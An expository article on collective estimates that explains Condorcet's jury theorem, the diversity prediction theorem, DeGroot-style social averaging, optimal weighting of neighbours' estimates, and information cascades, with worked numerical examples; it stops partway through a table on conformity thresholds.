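# Individual competence and social weighting in collective estimates: when copying neighbours lowers accuracy

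## What a collective estimate is and what copying does to it

A collective estimate is a single answer that a group reaches by combining its members' judgements, for example by averaging forecasts or counting jurors' votes. Statisticians, political theorists and psychologists study such estimates because the combined answer is often closer to the truth than a typical member's, an effect called "the wisdom of crowds". The usual explanation is that people err in different directions, so their errors partly cancel.

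People in groups rarely judge alone, though. They hear what others think and move towards it, and can pick up knowledge they lacked or mistakes they would not have made. How much a member should copy others rather than trust their own knowledge depends on how good everyone's knowledge is, how hard it was to get, and who can see whom.

### Estimating a number and choosing between two answers

The classic example of a group estimating a quantity is a weight-judging competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards and analysed the 787 legible ones. He reported in *Vox Populi* (1907) that the competitors included butchers and farmers, some of them expert judges of cattle, as well as people who relied on hearsay or fancy. He used the median as the crowd's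 estimate, because a majority of the competitors would reject any other value as too high or too low. The median was 1,207 lb, and the true weight was 1,198 lb.

Both figures were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found that the median was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb. The mean guess was also 1,197 lb, so it had no error.

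Other groups have to choose between two answers, one of which is right. The standard example is a jury deciding whether a defendant is guilty, where the group's answer is whatever the majority says. Centola (2022), in *The network science of collective intelligence*, points out that a crowd can hit a number exactly even if nobody in it guessed that number, because overestimates offset underestimates. A vote can't produce an answer between the two options, so the right one wins only if enough members already hold it. Sometimes the wording of the question determines which task a group faces. "Will it rain?" calls for a vote, while "How likely is rain?" calls for an average.

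A member's private information is what they know or observe without looking at the others, and their competence is how good a judgement they make from it. Competence is the probability of being right on a two-way choice, and precision, meaning a small variance in the member's errors, on a numerical question. Individual accuracy is how close the members' own judgements are to the truth on average or, for a vote, the share of them that are right. Collective accuracy is how close the mean, median or majority is to the truth, and it can move in the opposite direction from individual accuracy.

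### Majority votes and Condorcet's theorem

The case for trusting majorities goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The modern version, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that voters are independent, so learning whether one is right does not change the probability that another is. It also assumes that every voter has the same probability $p > 1/2$ of being right. The majority's probability of being right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

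Take five voters who are each right with probability 0.7. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2+\binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3+0.7^5=0.309+0.360+0.168=0.837$$

If voters decide independently and each is right with probability 0.7, a majority vote is correct with probability 0.784 for three voters and 0.922 for eleven. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. With five voters who are each right with probability 0.3, the majority is correct only 16 per cent of the time.

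The group's accuracy depends on its members voting independently. Suppose two of the five skip the evidence and copy a third. Those three always form a majority, so the group is right exactly when the third voter is, and its accuracy drops from 0.837 to 0.7. Each member is still right 70 per cent of the time, so a survey of individual accuracy would show no change.

The effect of copying also depends on when it happens. If all five members first judge the evidence for themselves, then see each other's answers and all switch to the majority view, each member's accuracy rises from 0.7 to 0.837 while the group's stays at 0.837. If people instead choose one after another and copy rather than contribute their own judgment, the result can be an information cascade, in which successive members follow earlier choices regardless of their own information.

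Voters who never speak to one another can still violate the independence assumption. A secret ballot stops one juror's vote from influencing another's, but all the jurors have heard the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can mislead them all. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry treats the claim that large groups are nearly infallible as untenable. It favours a version in which voters are competent on most cases and misled on some. Larger groups are still more accurate under that version, but only up to a ceiling set by the evidence. If the evidence misleads jurors in one case out of ten, even a jury of a million gets that case wrong.

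When competence is unequal, adding voters can also lower accuracy. If one voter is right 90 per cent of the time and two independent colleagues are each right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of the three is right 79.2 per cent of the time. A group with one expert therefore has to consider whose votes should count, as well as how many.

### The diversity prediction theorem

For numerical estimates the basic result is an identity, which means that it holds for any set of numbers whatever. Write $\theta$ for the truth, $x_i$ for the estimate of member $i$, and $c$ for the mean of the $n$ estimates. Then

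$$(c-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-c)^2$$

The left side is the squared error of the group mean. The right side is the average squared individual error minus the diversity of the group, which is the variance of the estimates around their mean. To prove this, we can split each error $x_i-\theta$ into $(x_i-c)+(c-\theta)$, square it and average over the group. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The identity holds whether or not the members are independent.

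If the truth is 100 and three members estimate 80, 110 and 140, the mean is 110 and its squared error is 100. The members' own squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. Their squared distances from the mean are 900, 0 and 900, which average 600. The difference between these averages is 100, which equals the squared error of the mean, as it must. Galton's ox is an extreme case because the mean had no error, so all of the individual error was diversity. The standard deviation of the guesses, about 62 lb, was therefore also the size of a typical competitor's error.

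The two terms on the right of the theorem do not vary independently, so increasing diversity does not necessarily reduce the group's error. People often read the theorem as a recommendation to increase diversity because subtracting a larger number leaves a smaller error. But if the three members had said 50, 110 and 170, diversity would have quadrupled to 2,400, average individual error would have risen to 2,500, and the mean would have been exactly as wrong as before. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) raises this objection, arguing that high diversity requires average individual error that is at least as high, so diversity alone is a poor guide to how good the group's answer will be.

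The mean also need not be more accurate than most of the members. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the theorem guarantees only that the mean's squared error is no greater than the members' average squared error. If the true value is 100, and four people out of five say 100 while the fifth says 200, the mean is 120, which is less accurate than four of the five estimates.

### What happens when members copy

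Copying needs a rule. A neighbour is a member whose judgement another member can see, and a member's degree is the number of neighbours they have. The social weight $s$ is the share of a member's final judgement that comes from neighbours, from 0 for someone who ignores them to 1 for someone who only copies. Most models in the field use some version of the following:

new judgement = (1 − social weight) × own estimate + social weight × neighbours' average

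or, in symbols, with $\bar{x}_{N(i)}$ for the average estimate of member $i$'s neighbours,

$$x_i'=(1-s_i)\,x_i+s_i\,\bar{x}_{N(i)}$$

Mahjabin and Baten (2025), in *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks*, write the rule with the weight that members put on themselves, so their $\alpha$ is $1-s$. They apply it round after round, as a model of repeated averaging. Zafeiris and Vicsek (2013), in *Group performance is maximized by hierarchical competence distribution*, call the social weight "pliancy" and use a looser form that also covers votes. Each member makes a guess whose quality depends on competence, and combines it with the neighbours' behaviour by averaging if the task involves numbers or by counting if it involves votes.

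If the three members who said 80, 110 and 140 all see one another's estimates and each moves halfway to the group mean, their estimates become 95, 110 and 125. (Because the mean includes a member's own estimate, this is the same as giving the average of the other two a social weight of one third.) The average squared individual error falls from 700 to 250 and diversity from 600 to 150, but the mean is still 110, with a squared error of 100.

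Copying cut the members' error by almost two thirds but had no effect on the group's answer. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, attribute a good part of the disagreement in the experimental literature to this difference in what is measured. Researchers on advice-taking have mostly measured individuals, researchers on social networks have mostly measured groups, and they have reached opposite conclusions. Which measure matters depends on what the estimates are for. Doctors who confer and then each treat their own patients need individual accuracy, whereas a committee that publishes one forecast needs collective accuracy.

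The mean did not change in the example because the three members had equal influence. When influence is unequal, the mean moves, and the direction depends on whom the others follow. Centralisation is the degree to which influence in a network is concentrated in a few members. Pilgrim and Becker measure it by how much influence varies from person to person, so it is zero when everyone has equal influence. The last three rows below show the same group when one member listens to nobody and the other two see only that member.

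| What the members do | Estimates afterwards | Mean | Average squared individual error | Diversity | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their own estimates | 80, 110, 140 | 110 | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| All move halfway to the group mean | 95, 110, 125 | 110 | 250 | 150 | 100 |
| Two move a quarter of the way to the member at 140 | 95, 117.5, 140 | 117.5 | 643.75 | 337.5 | 306.25 |
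| Two move halfway to the member at 140 | 110, 125, 140 | 125 | 775 | 150 | 625 |
| Two move halfway to the member at 80 | 80, 95, 110 | 95 | 175 | 150 | 25 |

The third row is the awkward one. The group's answer has become three times as wrong by squared error, and yet the members are on average slightly more accurate than they were. Pilgrim and Becker explain such cases by applying the diversity theorem before and after the copying and subtracting:

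change in individual error = change in group error + change in diversity

In this example, the equation gives −56.25 = 206.25 − 262.5. Whenever people become more alike, individuals gain more, or lose less, than the group does, and they can gain while the group loses. The equation is arithmetic, so no experiment could contradict it, but data can show how often people become more alike. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six published experiments and found that diversity fell in 90 per cent of the 2,236 cases in which a group worked on an estimation task.

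Even when copying improves accuracy on average, it can make some members less accurate. A member who had started at exactly 100 would have lost accuracy by moving towards the mean of 110, and would have had no way of knowing it.

### Cheap copying and shared errors

The danger that writers on crowds usually cite is that copying makes errors shared, so that they no longer cancel. Scott Page, a University of Michigan social scientist whose name the diversity theorem often carries, gives a formula that shows when this matters. The expected squared error of a group's mean is

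$$B^2+\frac{1}{n}V+\frac{n-1}{n}C$$

where $B$ is the bias that remains after averaging over the members, $V$ is the average variance of a member's errors, and $C$ is the average covariance between two members' errors, a measure of how far they err together. In a large group the $V$ term shrinks towards nothing and the $C$ term hardly shrinks at all.

If ten unbiased members make independent errors with a variance of 100, their mean has an expected squared error of 10. If all of them then move halfway to the group mean, each member's variance drops to 32.5 and the covariance rises from 0 to 7.5. The formula gives 3.25 + 6.75, which is still 10. The members' errors are now correlated, but their mean is just as accurate because it still includes each member's own information and weights all ten equally.

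Copying makes the group less accurate when it replaces learning. Zafeiris and Vicsek treat competence as a burden on the group, since it takes study and experience to acquire, while looking at a neighbour's answer takes almost no effort. A member who expects to copy therefore has little reason to learn. Suppose only two of the ten members learn, again with independent errors of variance 100, and all ten adopt the average of those two. Every member, including the eight who did not learn, now has an error variance of 50, half that of someone who learns and judges alone. But the covariance between members' errors is also 50, so the expected squared error of the group's answer is 50, five times what it would have been if all ten had learned.

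## How much weight a neighbour's number deserves

Suppose every member has finished learning and has an estimate, and one of them sees a neighbour's number. How far that member should move towards it depends on how large the two people's errors usually are and on whether they tend to make the same errors.

### Two independent estimates

Call the member's own estimate $x_1$ and the neighbour's $x_2$. Assume that both are unbiased, so that their errors average zero over many questions, and that the errors are independent, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. Whatever social weight $s$ the member chooses, the combined estimate $(1-s)x_1+s\,x_2$ is also unbiased, so the only thing left to minimise is its variance:

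$$V(s)=(1-s)^2\sigma_1^2+s^2\sigma_2^2$$

The derivative, $-2(1-s)\sigma_1^2+2s\sigma_2^2$, is zero at

$$s^*=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

Inverse-variance weighting, the best way to combine the two estimates, weights each in proportion to its precision, which is one over its variance. The combined precision is the sum of the two, $1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2$, which is higher than either person's alone. Even a poor neighbour's estimate therefore deserves some weight, as long as the errors are independent.

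Take a member whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 and a neighbour whose errors have one of 20.

| Social weight | Variance of the result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the neighbour) | 100 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 85 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 (best) | 80 | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 85 | 9.2 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 (plain average) | 125 | 11.2 |
| 1 (copy the neighbour) | 400 | 20.0 |

The variance of the combined estimate is a parabola centred on the best weight, so listening to the neighbour helps until the weight reaches twice the best weight. Here that limit is 0.4. A plain average of the two numbers beats the member's own estimate only if the neighbour's variance is less than three times the member's, which means a standard deviation less than about 1.7 times as large. If the neighbour is at least as accurate as the member, no weight makes the estimate worse.

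By the same calculation, the neighbour should use a social weight of 0.8. If both use the correct weights, they end up with the same number.

The same rule gives neighbours more total weight when there are more of them. Four independent neighbours, each with a standard deviation of 20, are together as precise as the member. They therefore deserve half the weight, an eighth each, and the variance of the combined estimate falls to 50.

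All this assumes that the member knows the variances. Economists who combine forecasts have to estimate them from past errors. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that the theoretically optimal weights, which Bates and Granger introduced in 1969, perform poorly in practice, and that simple combinations keep beating sophisticated ones. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. It arises partly because optimal weights gain little when forecasters are about equally good. With standard deviations of 10 and 11, the best weight gives a variance of 54.8 and the plain average 55.2, so a small mistake in estimating the weight cancels the gain. The plain average is a sensible default among people of similar skill, but a bad choice in the table above, where the neighbour's errors are twice as large.

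### Errors that neighbours share

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. People who read the same reports tend to be wrong together, and *Combining Forecasts* (2020), a review of studies on the subject, concludes that forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so. If the two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance gains a term $2s(1-s)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$, and the best social weight becomes

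$$s^*=\frac{\sigma_1^2-\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

If the correlation in the example is 0.5, the variance simplifies to $100+300s^2$. The best social weight is now zero, and any movement towards the neighbour's number makes the estimate less accurate. With these standard deviations, a correlation of 0.5 is what we would see if the neighbour had copied the member's number and added independent errors with a variance of 300.

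The best weight reaches zero when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. Above that it is negative, as *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) explains for physicists who merge measurements of one quantity. At a correlation of 0.8 it is minus one third, so a member who said 90 and hears 120 should answer 80, which is below both estimates. This works because the neighbour's errors are now exaggerated versions of the member's own, so a neighbour who is far too high is a sign that the member is a little too high. The variance falls to 80, as low as with independent errors. But this method needs an accurate estimate of the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.5, the same weight of minus one third raises the variance to 133.

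When two people are equally competent, the best weight on a neighbour's number is one half whether or not their errors are correlated, but correlation reduces the benefit of averaging. If each person's error variance is 100, averaging lowers it to 50 when their errors are independent, to 75 at a correlation of 0.5, and only to 95 at 0.9.

Unlike correlated errors, which vary from one question to the next, a shared bias is a constant error in one direction, and no choice of weights can remove it. If both people in the original example guess 15 too high on average and their errors are otherwise independent, the best social weight is still 0.2, but the typical (root-mean-square) error only falls from 18.0 to 17.5. The two people also can't discover the bias by comparing their estimates, because it shifts both by the same amount.

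Biases that differ between members are easier to deal with. Tian, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, look for the social weights that minimise a group's bias. If all members err in the same direction, influence should go to the least biased. If some guess too high and others too low, the weights can be chosen so that the biases cancel. The paper recommends removing as much bias as possible before reducing variance, because low variance around a biased mean still gives a poor estimate.

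That order of priorities makes sense only when the biases are large. Suppose the member guesses 3 too high on average and the neighbour 6 too low. A social weight of one third removes the bias and gives a mean squared error of 88.9. The old weight of 0.2 leaves a bias of 1.2 but gives a lower error, 81.4. If both biases are five times as large, the error is still 88.9 with a weight of one third but rises to 116 with a weight of 0.2.

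### Repeated averaging: the DeGroot model

A single exchange of numbers is unusual. People talk, revise and talk again. The standard model of this, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, has every member average again in every round:

$$x_i(t+1)=(1-s_i)\,x_i(t)+s_i\sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is member $i$'s estimate in round $t$, and $P_{ij}$ is the share of $i$'s attention that goes to neighbour $j$. These shares are fixed and add up to 1. Provided that every member's estimate can reach every other member, directly or through others, and that nobody ignores their neighbours entirely, the group converges on one number. (An exception is two members who each copy the other in full every round, because they swap estimates forever.) The consensus is a weighted average of the first estimates:

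$$c=\sum_i p_i\,x_i(0)$$

The weight $p_i$ is member $i$'s long-run influence, which some authors call social power. The influences add up to 1. If the first estimates are unbiased and independent, the variance of the consensus is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c)=\sum_i p_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

Diversity is now zero, so by the diversity prediction theorem every member is exactly as wrong as the group.

Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022) show in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* that a member's long-run influence is proportional to $\pi_i/s_i$, where $s_i$ is their social weight and $\pi_i$ is their centrality, meaning the influence they would have if everybody used the same social weight. Centrality depends only on who pays attention to whom. For a given centrality, a member who halves their social weight doubles their influence relative to everyone else.

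This changes the advice for the pair with standard deviations of 10 and 20. Suppose both use a social weight of 0.2, which was the best choice for the more accurate member in a single exchange. That member's error has a standard deviation of 8.9 after one round, 9.3 after two, 9.9 after three and 10.4 after four, which is worse than the 10 it would have had without listening. The consensus ends up at 11.2, the same as a plain average, because the two members have equal centrality and equal social weights. The accurate member's error grows after the first round because it keeps moving a fifth of the way towards a neighbour who has moved only a little. If the neighbour had used a social weight of 0.8, both would have reached 8.9 in the first round and stayed there.

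In simulations of face-to-face discussion, groups also did best when members moved only a little at a time. Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions*, modelled groups of three in which one randomly chosen member speaks at a time and each listener moves some fraction of the way towards the speaker's estimate. Among equally good judges, the fraction that minimised the members' average final error was about 0.2, whereas three such judges who see one another's estimates just once should give each estimate a weight of one third. In a group with two good judges and one poor one, average error was lowest when the good judges moved about 0.2 of the way towards each other and ignored the poor judge, who moved about 0.7 of the way towards each of them.

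### Members who keep returning to their first estimate

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen changed one term in the update. In their model the member's own weight goes to the estimate they started with, and no longer to the one they held a moment ago:

$$x_i(t+1)=(1-s_i)\,x_i(0)+s_i\sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Each member's estimate still settles, but the members generally don't end on the same number. If the same pair use social weights of 0.2 in this model, the accurate member's final estimate is five sixths their own first estimate and one sixth the neighbour's, with a standard deviation of 9.0. The neighbour ends with the reverse mixture and a standard deviation of 16.8. Both ended at 11.2 in the DeGroot model, so the anchor makes the accurate member more accurate and the neighbour less accurate. The group's mean is the same in both models because each first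 estimate still counts for half of it.

In *Consensus and Disagreement*, Banerjee and Compte (2022) give a reason for people to keep returning to their first number even after improving on it, which is that they mishear each other. They add a small persistent error to what each member takes in from their neighbours, and show that opinions in the DeGroot model then drift without limit. Suppose two members both start at 100 with social weights of 0.2, and one always hears the other's number as one unit higher than it is. That member moves up, the other follows, and their average rises by 0.1 in every round for as long as they keep talking. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, where members keep returning to their first numbers, the same mishearing leads the first member to settle at 100.21 and the other at 100.04.

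Banerjee and Compte then let each member choose a rule to make their own long-run estimate as accurate as possible. Each rule sets the weight on the member's first estimate, which is $1-s$ in the notation used here, and the speed at which the member adjusts. If everyone hears perfectly, all members put no lasting weight on their first estimate and choose speeds that combine everyone's information in the best possible way. If there is even slight mishearing, everyone keeps some weight on their first estimate.

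Even slight mishearing justifies a surprisingly large weight on one's own first estimate. Suppose two members are equally competent, and the variance of the mishearing is a thousandth of the variance of their first estimates. Banerjee and Compte's formulas then imply that each will keep a weight of about 0.12 on their first estimate, though both would be more accurate if they kept 0.21. They choose too little because each considers only their own final error. A member who keeps more weight on their first estimate also passes on information with less accumulated mishearing, but this benefits the other member.

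### Who should hold the influence

Tian, Wang and Bullo say that social influence improves a group if the variance of its consensus, $\sum_i p_i^2\sigma_i^2$, is smaller than the variance of a plain average of the members' first estimates, $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, which they could have had without talking. Influence undermines the group if the consensus variance is larger. Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of member $i$'s first estimate and $p_i$ is its weight in the consensus. They assume unbiased, independent first estimates, and their main results cover any process that ends in weighted averages of those estimates, including the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models.

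If all members are equally competent, influence can at best match the plain average, and it does so only when everyone has equal influence. If competence varies, the group does best when each member's influence is exactly proportional to their precision, $1/\sigma_i^2$, which gives the group a variance of $1/\sum_i(1/\sigma_i^2)$. This is inverse-variance weighting again, with weights set by the network. Influence always harms the group if less accurate members have at least as much of it as more accurate ones and some have more.

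Giving more accurate members more influence does not always help, however, because they can have too much. Suppose a group has ten members, nine with an error variance of 100 and one with a variance of 80. The plain average has a variance of 9.80, and the ideal weights reduce it only to 9.76. If the best member's share of the influence rises above about 14 per cent, with the rest split equally, the group does worse than the plain average. If everyone follows the best member, the variance is 80. Tian, Wang and Bullo prove that influence is sure to help if, for any two members, the more accurate one has more influence and the ratio of their influence is no larger than the ratio of their precisions.

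In small groups with large differences in skill, weights can be less accurate and still improve on the plain average. If three members have variances of 1, 4 and 9, the plain average has a variance of 1.56, which is higher than the best member's. Any weighting that ranks the members correctly improves on this average, even one that gives all the weight to the best member.

A member's influence in the DeGroot model is proportional to centrality divided by social weight, so these results also show how susceptible people should be. When all members are equally central, social influence improves the group's estimate if the less accurate of any two members has the higher social weight, and the ratio of their weights is again no greater than the ratio of their error variances. The optimal social weights are exactly proportional to error variances, like the 0.2 and 0.8 of the pair. The group's estimate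 gets worse if the more accurate members are more easily swayed.

This fits an old finding about the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates over several rounds. Experts who kept their estimates were more accurate than those who changed them. But Tian, Wang and Bullo show that when members differ in centrality, this pattern doesn't guarantee that the more accurate members have enough influence. An expert who won't change their estimate may still have too little influence if hardly anyone listens to them, and a well-connected amateur may have too much even if they are open to persuasion.

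### Members who tune their own weights

Nobody in an ordinary group assigns influence in proportion to precision. In *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation*, Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov (2025) ask whether members could reach the right weights by each trying to improve their own accuracy. They treat this as a game built on the DeGroot model. The shares of attention $P_{ij}$ are fixed, and each member chooses only how much weight to put on themselves, from 0 to 1, to minimize the variance of their own final estimate. (Their "self-confidence" $z$ is $1-s$.) In a Nash equilibrium, no member can lower the variance of their final estimate by changing only their own choice.

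The members' interests turn out to coincide. As long as nobody ignores the others completely, everyone finishes with the same estimate and hence the same error, so whatever helps one member helps them all. Como and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this kind are exactly the choices with

$$s_i=\alpha\,\pi_i\,\sigma_i^2$$

for some common constant $\alpha$ small enough to keep every $s_i$ at 1 or below. All of them give each member influence in proportion to precision and produce the minimum variance $1/\sum_i(1/\sigma_i^2)$, which is as good as a central planner with access to all the first estimates could manage.

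Only the ratios between social weights therefore matter. For the pair, with equal centralities, it is an equilibrium for the accurate member to give its neighbour a weight of 0.2 and the neighbour to give 0.8, and so are weights of 0.1 and 0.4. If the less accurate neighbour keeps its weight at 0.2, the accurate member's best reply is 0.05, a quarter of the weight that would be right in a single exchange.

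Como and colleagues analyse a group of four whose estimates have standard deviations of 0.32, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.29. Member 3, the least accurate, is also the most central. If all four give all their weight to their neighbours in every round, member 3 has the most influence and the consensus variance is 0.0298, slightly worse than the 0.0283 of a plain average. At the equilibria the variance is 0.0272, only 4 per cent below the plain average, because the four differ little in skill. Member 2 has the highest self-confidence despite not being the most accurate, because member 2 is the least central and would otherwise have too little influence.

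They also simulated how the group might reach an equilibrium, with one randomly chosen member at a time switching to whatever weight is currently best for them. With everyone starting at 0.5, member 3's social weight ended at 0.57 in one run and at about 0.96 in another. The two runs differed only in the order of moves, and their final accuracy was the same. Como and colleagues prove that this process reaches the set of optimal equilibria with probability 1 from any starting point.

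The result holds only if first estimates are unbiased and uncorrelated and members hear one another perfectly. When members mishear one another, as in Banerjee and Compte's model, the group no longer reaches the efficient outcome. Each member also needs to know which weight would reduce their final error, which depends on the centrality, accuracy and current weight of everyone in the group, including people they never see.

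There are bad equilibria too. Suppose ten members each have an error variance of 100, and two of them refuse to listen to anyone. The other eight end up with mixtures of those two people's estimates, and the group's mean has a variance of at least 50 when it could have been 10. Neither of the two gains by giving way alone, because the whole group would then converge on the other's estimate, which is no better than their own. Como and colleagues show that such deadlocks can occur only between members with exactly equal error variances. The deadlocks also break down in the adjustment process, where members choose at random among equally good weights. Giving way leaves either member no worse off, so one of them eventually starts to listen.

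## Why copying is riskier for yes-or-no answers

A member who sees a neighbour's numerical estimate can tell how far it is from their own and move part of the way towards it. A neighbour's yes or no carries much less information. Someone who thinks rain is 51 per cent likely and someone who thinks it is 99 per cent likely both answer yes, so an observer can't tell how confident either of them is.

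Suppose three forecasters start from even odds, gather independent evidence, and arrive at probabilities of rain of 55, 55 and 10 per cent. If they vote, rain wins two to one, because a vote ignores how much stronger the third forecaster's evidence is. If they share their probabilities instead, multiplying the odds (1.22 × 1.22 × 0.11 = 0.17) gives a 14 per cent chance of rain.

Votes lose this information even when everyone votes alone. Copying loses more, because a copied vote adds no independent evidence but looks the same as one that does.

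### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the standard account of information cascades. In its model, group members choose one after another between two options that are equally likely to be the better one. Each member sees all the earlier choices and has one private signal, independent of the others', which points to the better option with probability $p$. Everyone reasons perfectly, wants only to be right, and tosses a coin when the evidence is balanced.

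Let $p$ be 0.7. The first member has only their own signal and follows it. The second member can work out that signal from the first member's choice, and makes the same choice if their own signal agrees or tosses a coin if it conflicts. The first two members therefore both choose the better option with probability $0.7^2+\tfrac12(0.7)(0.3)=0.595$, and both choose the worse one with probability $0.3^2+\tfrac12(0.3)(0.7)=0.195$. They choose differently with the remaining probability of 0.21.

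If the first two members agree, the third has good reason to ignore their own signal. Two matching choices are right 75.3 per cent of the time (0.595 out of 0.79), while a private signal is right 70 per cent of the time. Even if the third member's signal points the other way, the first two have a 57 per cent chance of being right. The third member copies them whatever the signal, so the fourth learns nothing from the third's choice, faces the same odds and copies too, as does everyone after that.

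If the first two disagree, their signals must have conflicted. The third member is then in the first member's position, and the process starts again. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten members is $0.21^5$, or 0.04 per cent. The probability that the eventual cascade is correct is

$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}=\frac{0.595}{0.79}=0.753$$

The table gives the probability that the majority is right, both for these members and for members who have the same signals but vote without seeing one another's choices.

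| Members | Vote independently | Choose in turn, seeing earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.751 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.753 |
| 21 | 0.974 | 0.753 |

As the group grows, an independent majority becomes almost certain to be right, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. The accuracy of members who choose in turn never exceeds 75.3 per cent, so a majority vote of three independent people is more accurate than a queue of a million. Each member of the queue still gains by copying, because a late member is right 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent alone.

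If the members of the queue announced probabilities instead of choices, each person could work out every earlier signal. The first would say 70 or 30 per cent, and the second would say 84, 50 or 16 per cent. The eleventh would be right with probability 0.922, the same as a majority vote of eleven independent people.

Cascades rest on little evidence, which makes them easy to break as well as unreliable. Suppose a thousand members have copied one another and someone then publishes one new signal that is as reliable as a private one but favours the other option. Confidence in the popular option drops from 75.3 to 57 per cent. This is below the 70 per cent that a private signal justifies, so the next member goes back to using their own signal.

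### Who goes first, and which answers they may give

A slightly more competent first member can make the whole group less accurate. Suppose the first member's signal is right 72 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent. The second member no longer has a tie to break and copies the first, whose signal is better. Everybody else copies too, so the group is right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 75.3 per cent if the first member's signal were also right 70 per cent of the time. A more competent first member helps only if their signal is right more than 75.3 per cent of the time. In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) mention an old remedy. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority.

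A little overconfidence, however, can help. If the second member always follows their own signal when the evidence is balanced, they are right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if they tossed a coin. But their choice then reveals their signal, which raises the chance of a correct cascade from 0.753 to 0.806. If every member breaks ties this way, the chance rises to 0.845. Anderson and Holt produced the first laboratory cascades in 1997, and Weizsäcker's 2010 review of later experiments, cited in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), found that participants follow their own signals more often than is best for them.

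Allowing more possible answers doesn't always reveal more of what members know. Suppose members can answer no, undecided or yes, scored as 0, ½ and 1, and are penalised by the square of the distance between their answer and the truth. A first member with a positive signal is 70 per cent sure of yes, and answers "undecided" because 0.7 is closer to ½ than to 1. A first member with a negative signal also answers "undecided". The second member therefore learns nothing from the first and answers "undecided" too, as does everyone after them. The typical error is then 0.5, compared with 0.39 when members can answer only yes or no and break ties with their own signals.

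Answers on a continuous scale can also produce a cascade, as Abhijit Banerjee found in a 1992 model. Each member of a group chooses a number between 0 and 1 and is rewarded only for hitting the true value exactly. Some have a signal that is either exactly right or pure noise, and they don't know which. Because near misses aren't rewarded, a member who sees someone else's number has no reason to compromise between it and their own. They either copy the number or ignore it, and the group can settle on a wrong one. Numerical estimates are therefore safer than yes-or-no answers only when near misses are rewarded, so that a small change in someone's evidence changes their answer a little.

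### The share of social learners that lets the worse option win

In a cascade everyone reasons perfectly and acts once. Yang, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical-System Model Predicts When Social Learners Impair Collective Performance*, study a large group whose members keep reconsidering, and who follow simpler rules. Individual learners, who have a social weight of 0, judge the options for themselves, and a fraction $m$ of them favours the better option X. Social learners, whose social weight is 1, look only at how popular each option is. If a fraction $x$ of the group favours X, a fraction $f(x)$ of the social learners will come to favour it. Yang and colleagues call $f$ the conformity function. With a share $q$ of social learners, the group stops changing when

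$$x=(1-q)\,m+q\,f(x)$$

The outcome depends on the shape of $f$. If social learners copy a person picked at random, $f(x)=x$, so the only solution is $x=m$. For example, if 60 per cent of the individual learners favour X, then 60 per cent of the whole group will, however many members copy, as long as some don't.

If social learners exaggerate the majority, $f$ is S-shaped. An example is $f(x)=x^2/(x^2+(1-x)^2)$, which turns 60 per cent support into 69 per cent. Suppose first that the options are equally good, so $m=0.5$, and that support for X happens to rise from 50 to 51 per cent. This function has a slope of 2 at the midpoint, so about 52 per cent of the social learners will now choose X. If more than half of the group are social learners, overall support then rises above 51 per cent and keeps growing. Otherwise it falls back. The critical share is one over the slope:

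$$q_c=\frac{1}{f'(0.5)}$$

Yang and colleagues prove this for any increasing, symmetric conformity function. If the slope is 1 or less, there is no threshold.

When X is better, the critical share is higher. Solving the equation for $m=0.6$ with the same function gives a critical share of about 0.67.

| Share of social learners | Where support for the better option settles | Dividing line |
|---|---|---|
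| 0 | 60% | none |
| 0.5 | 75% | none |
| 0.7 | 86% or 25% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 91% or 14% | 47% |

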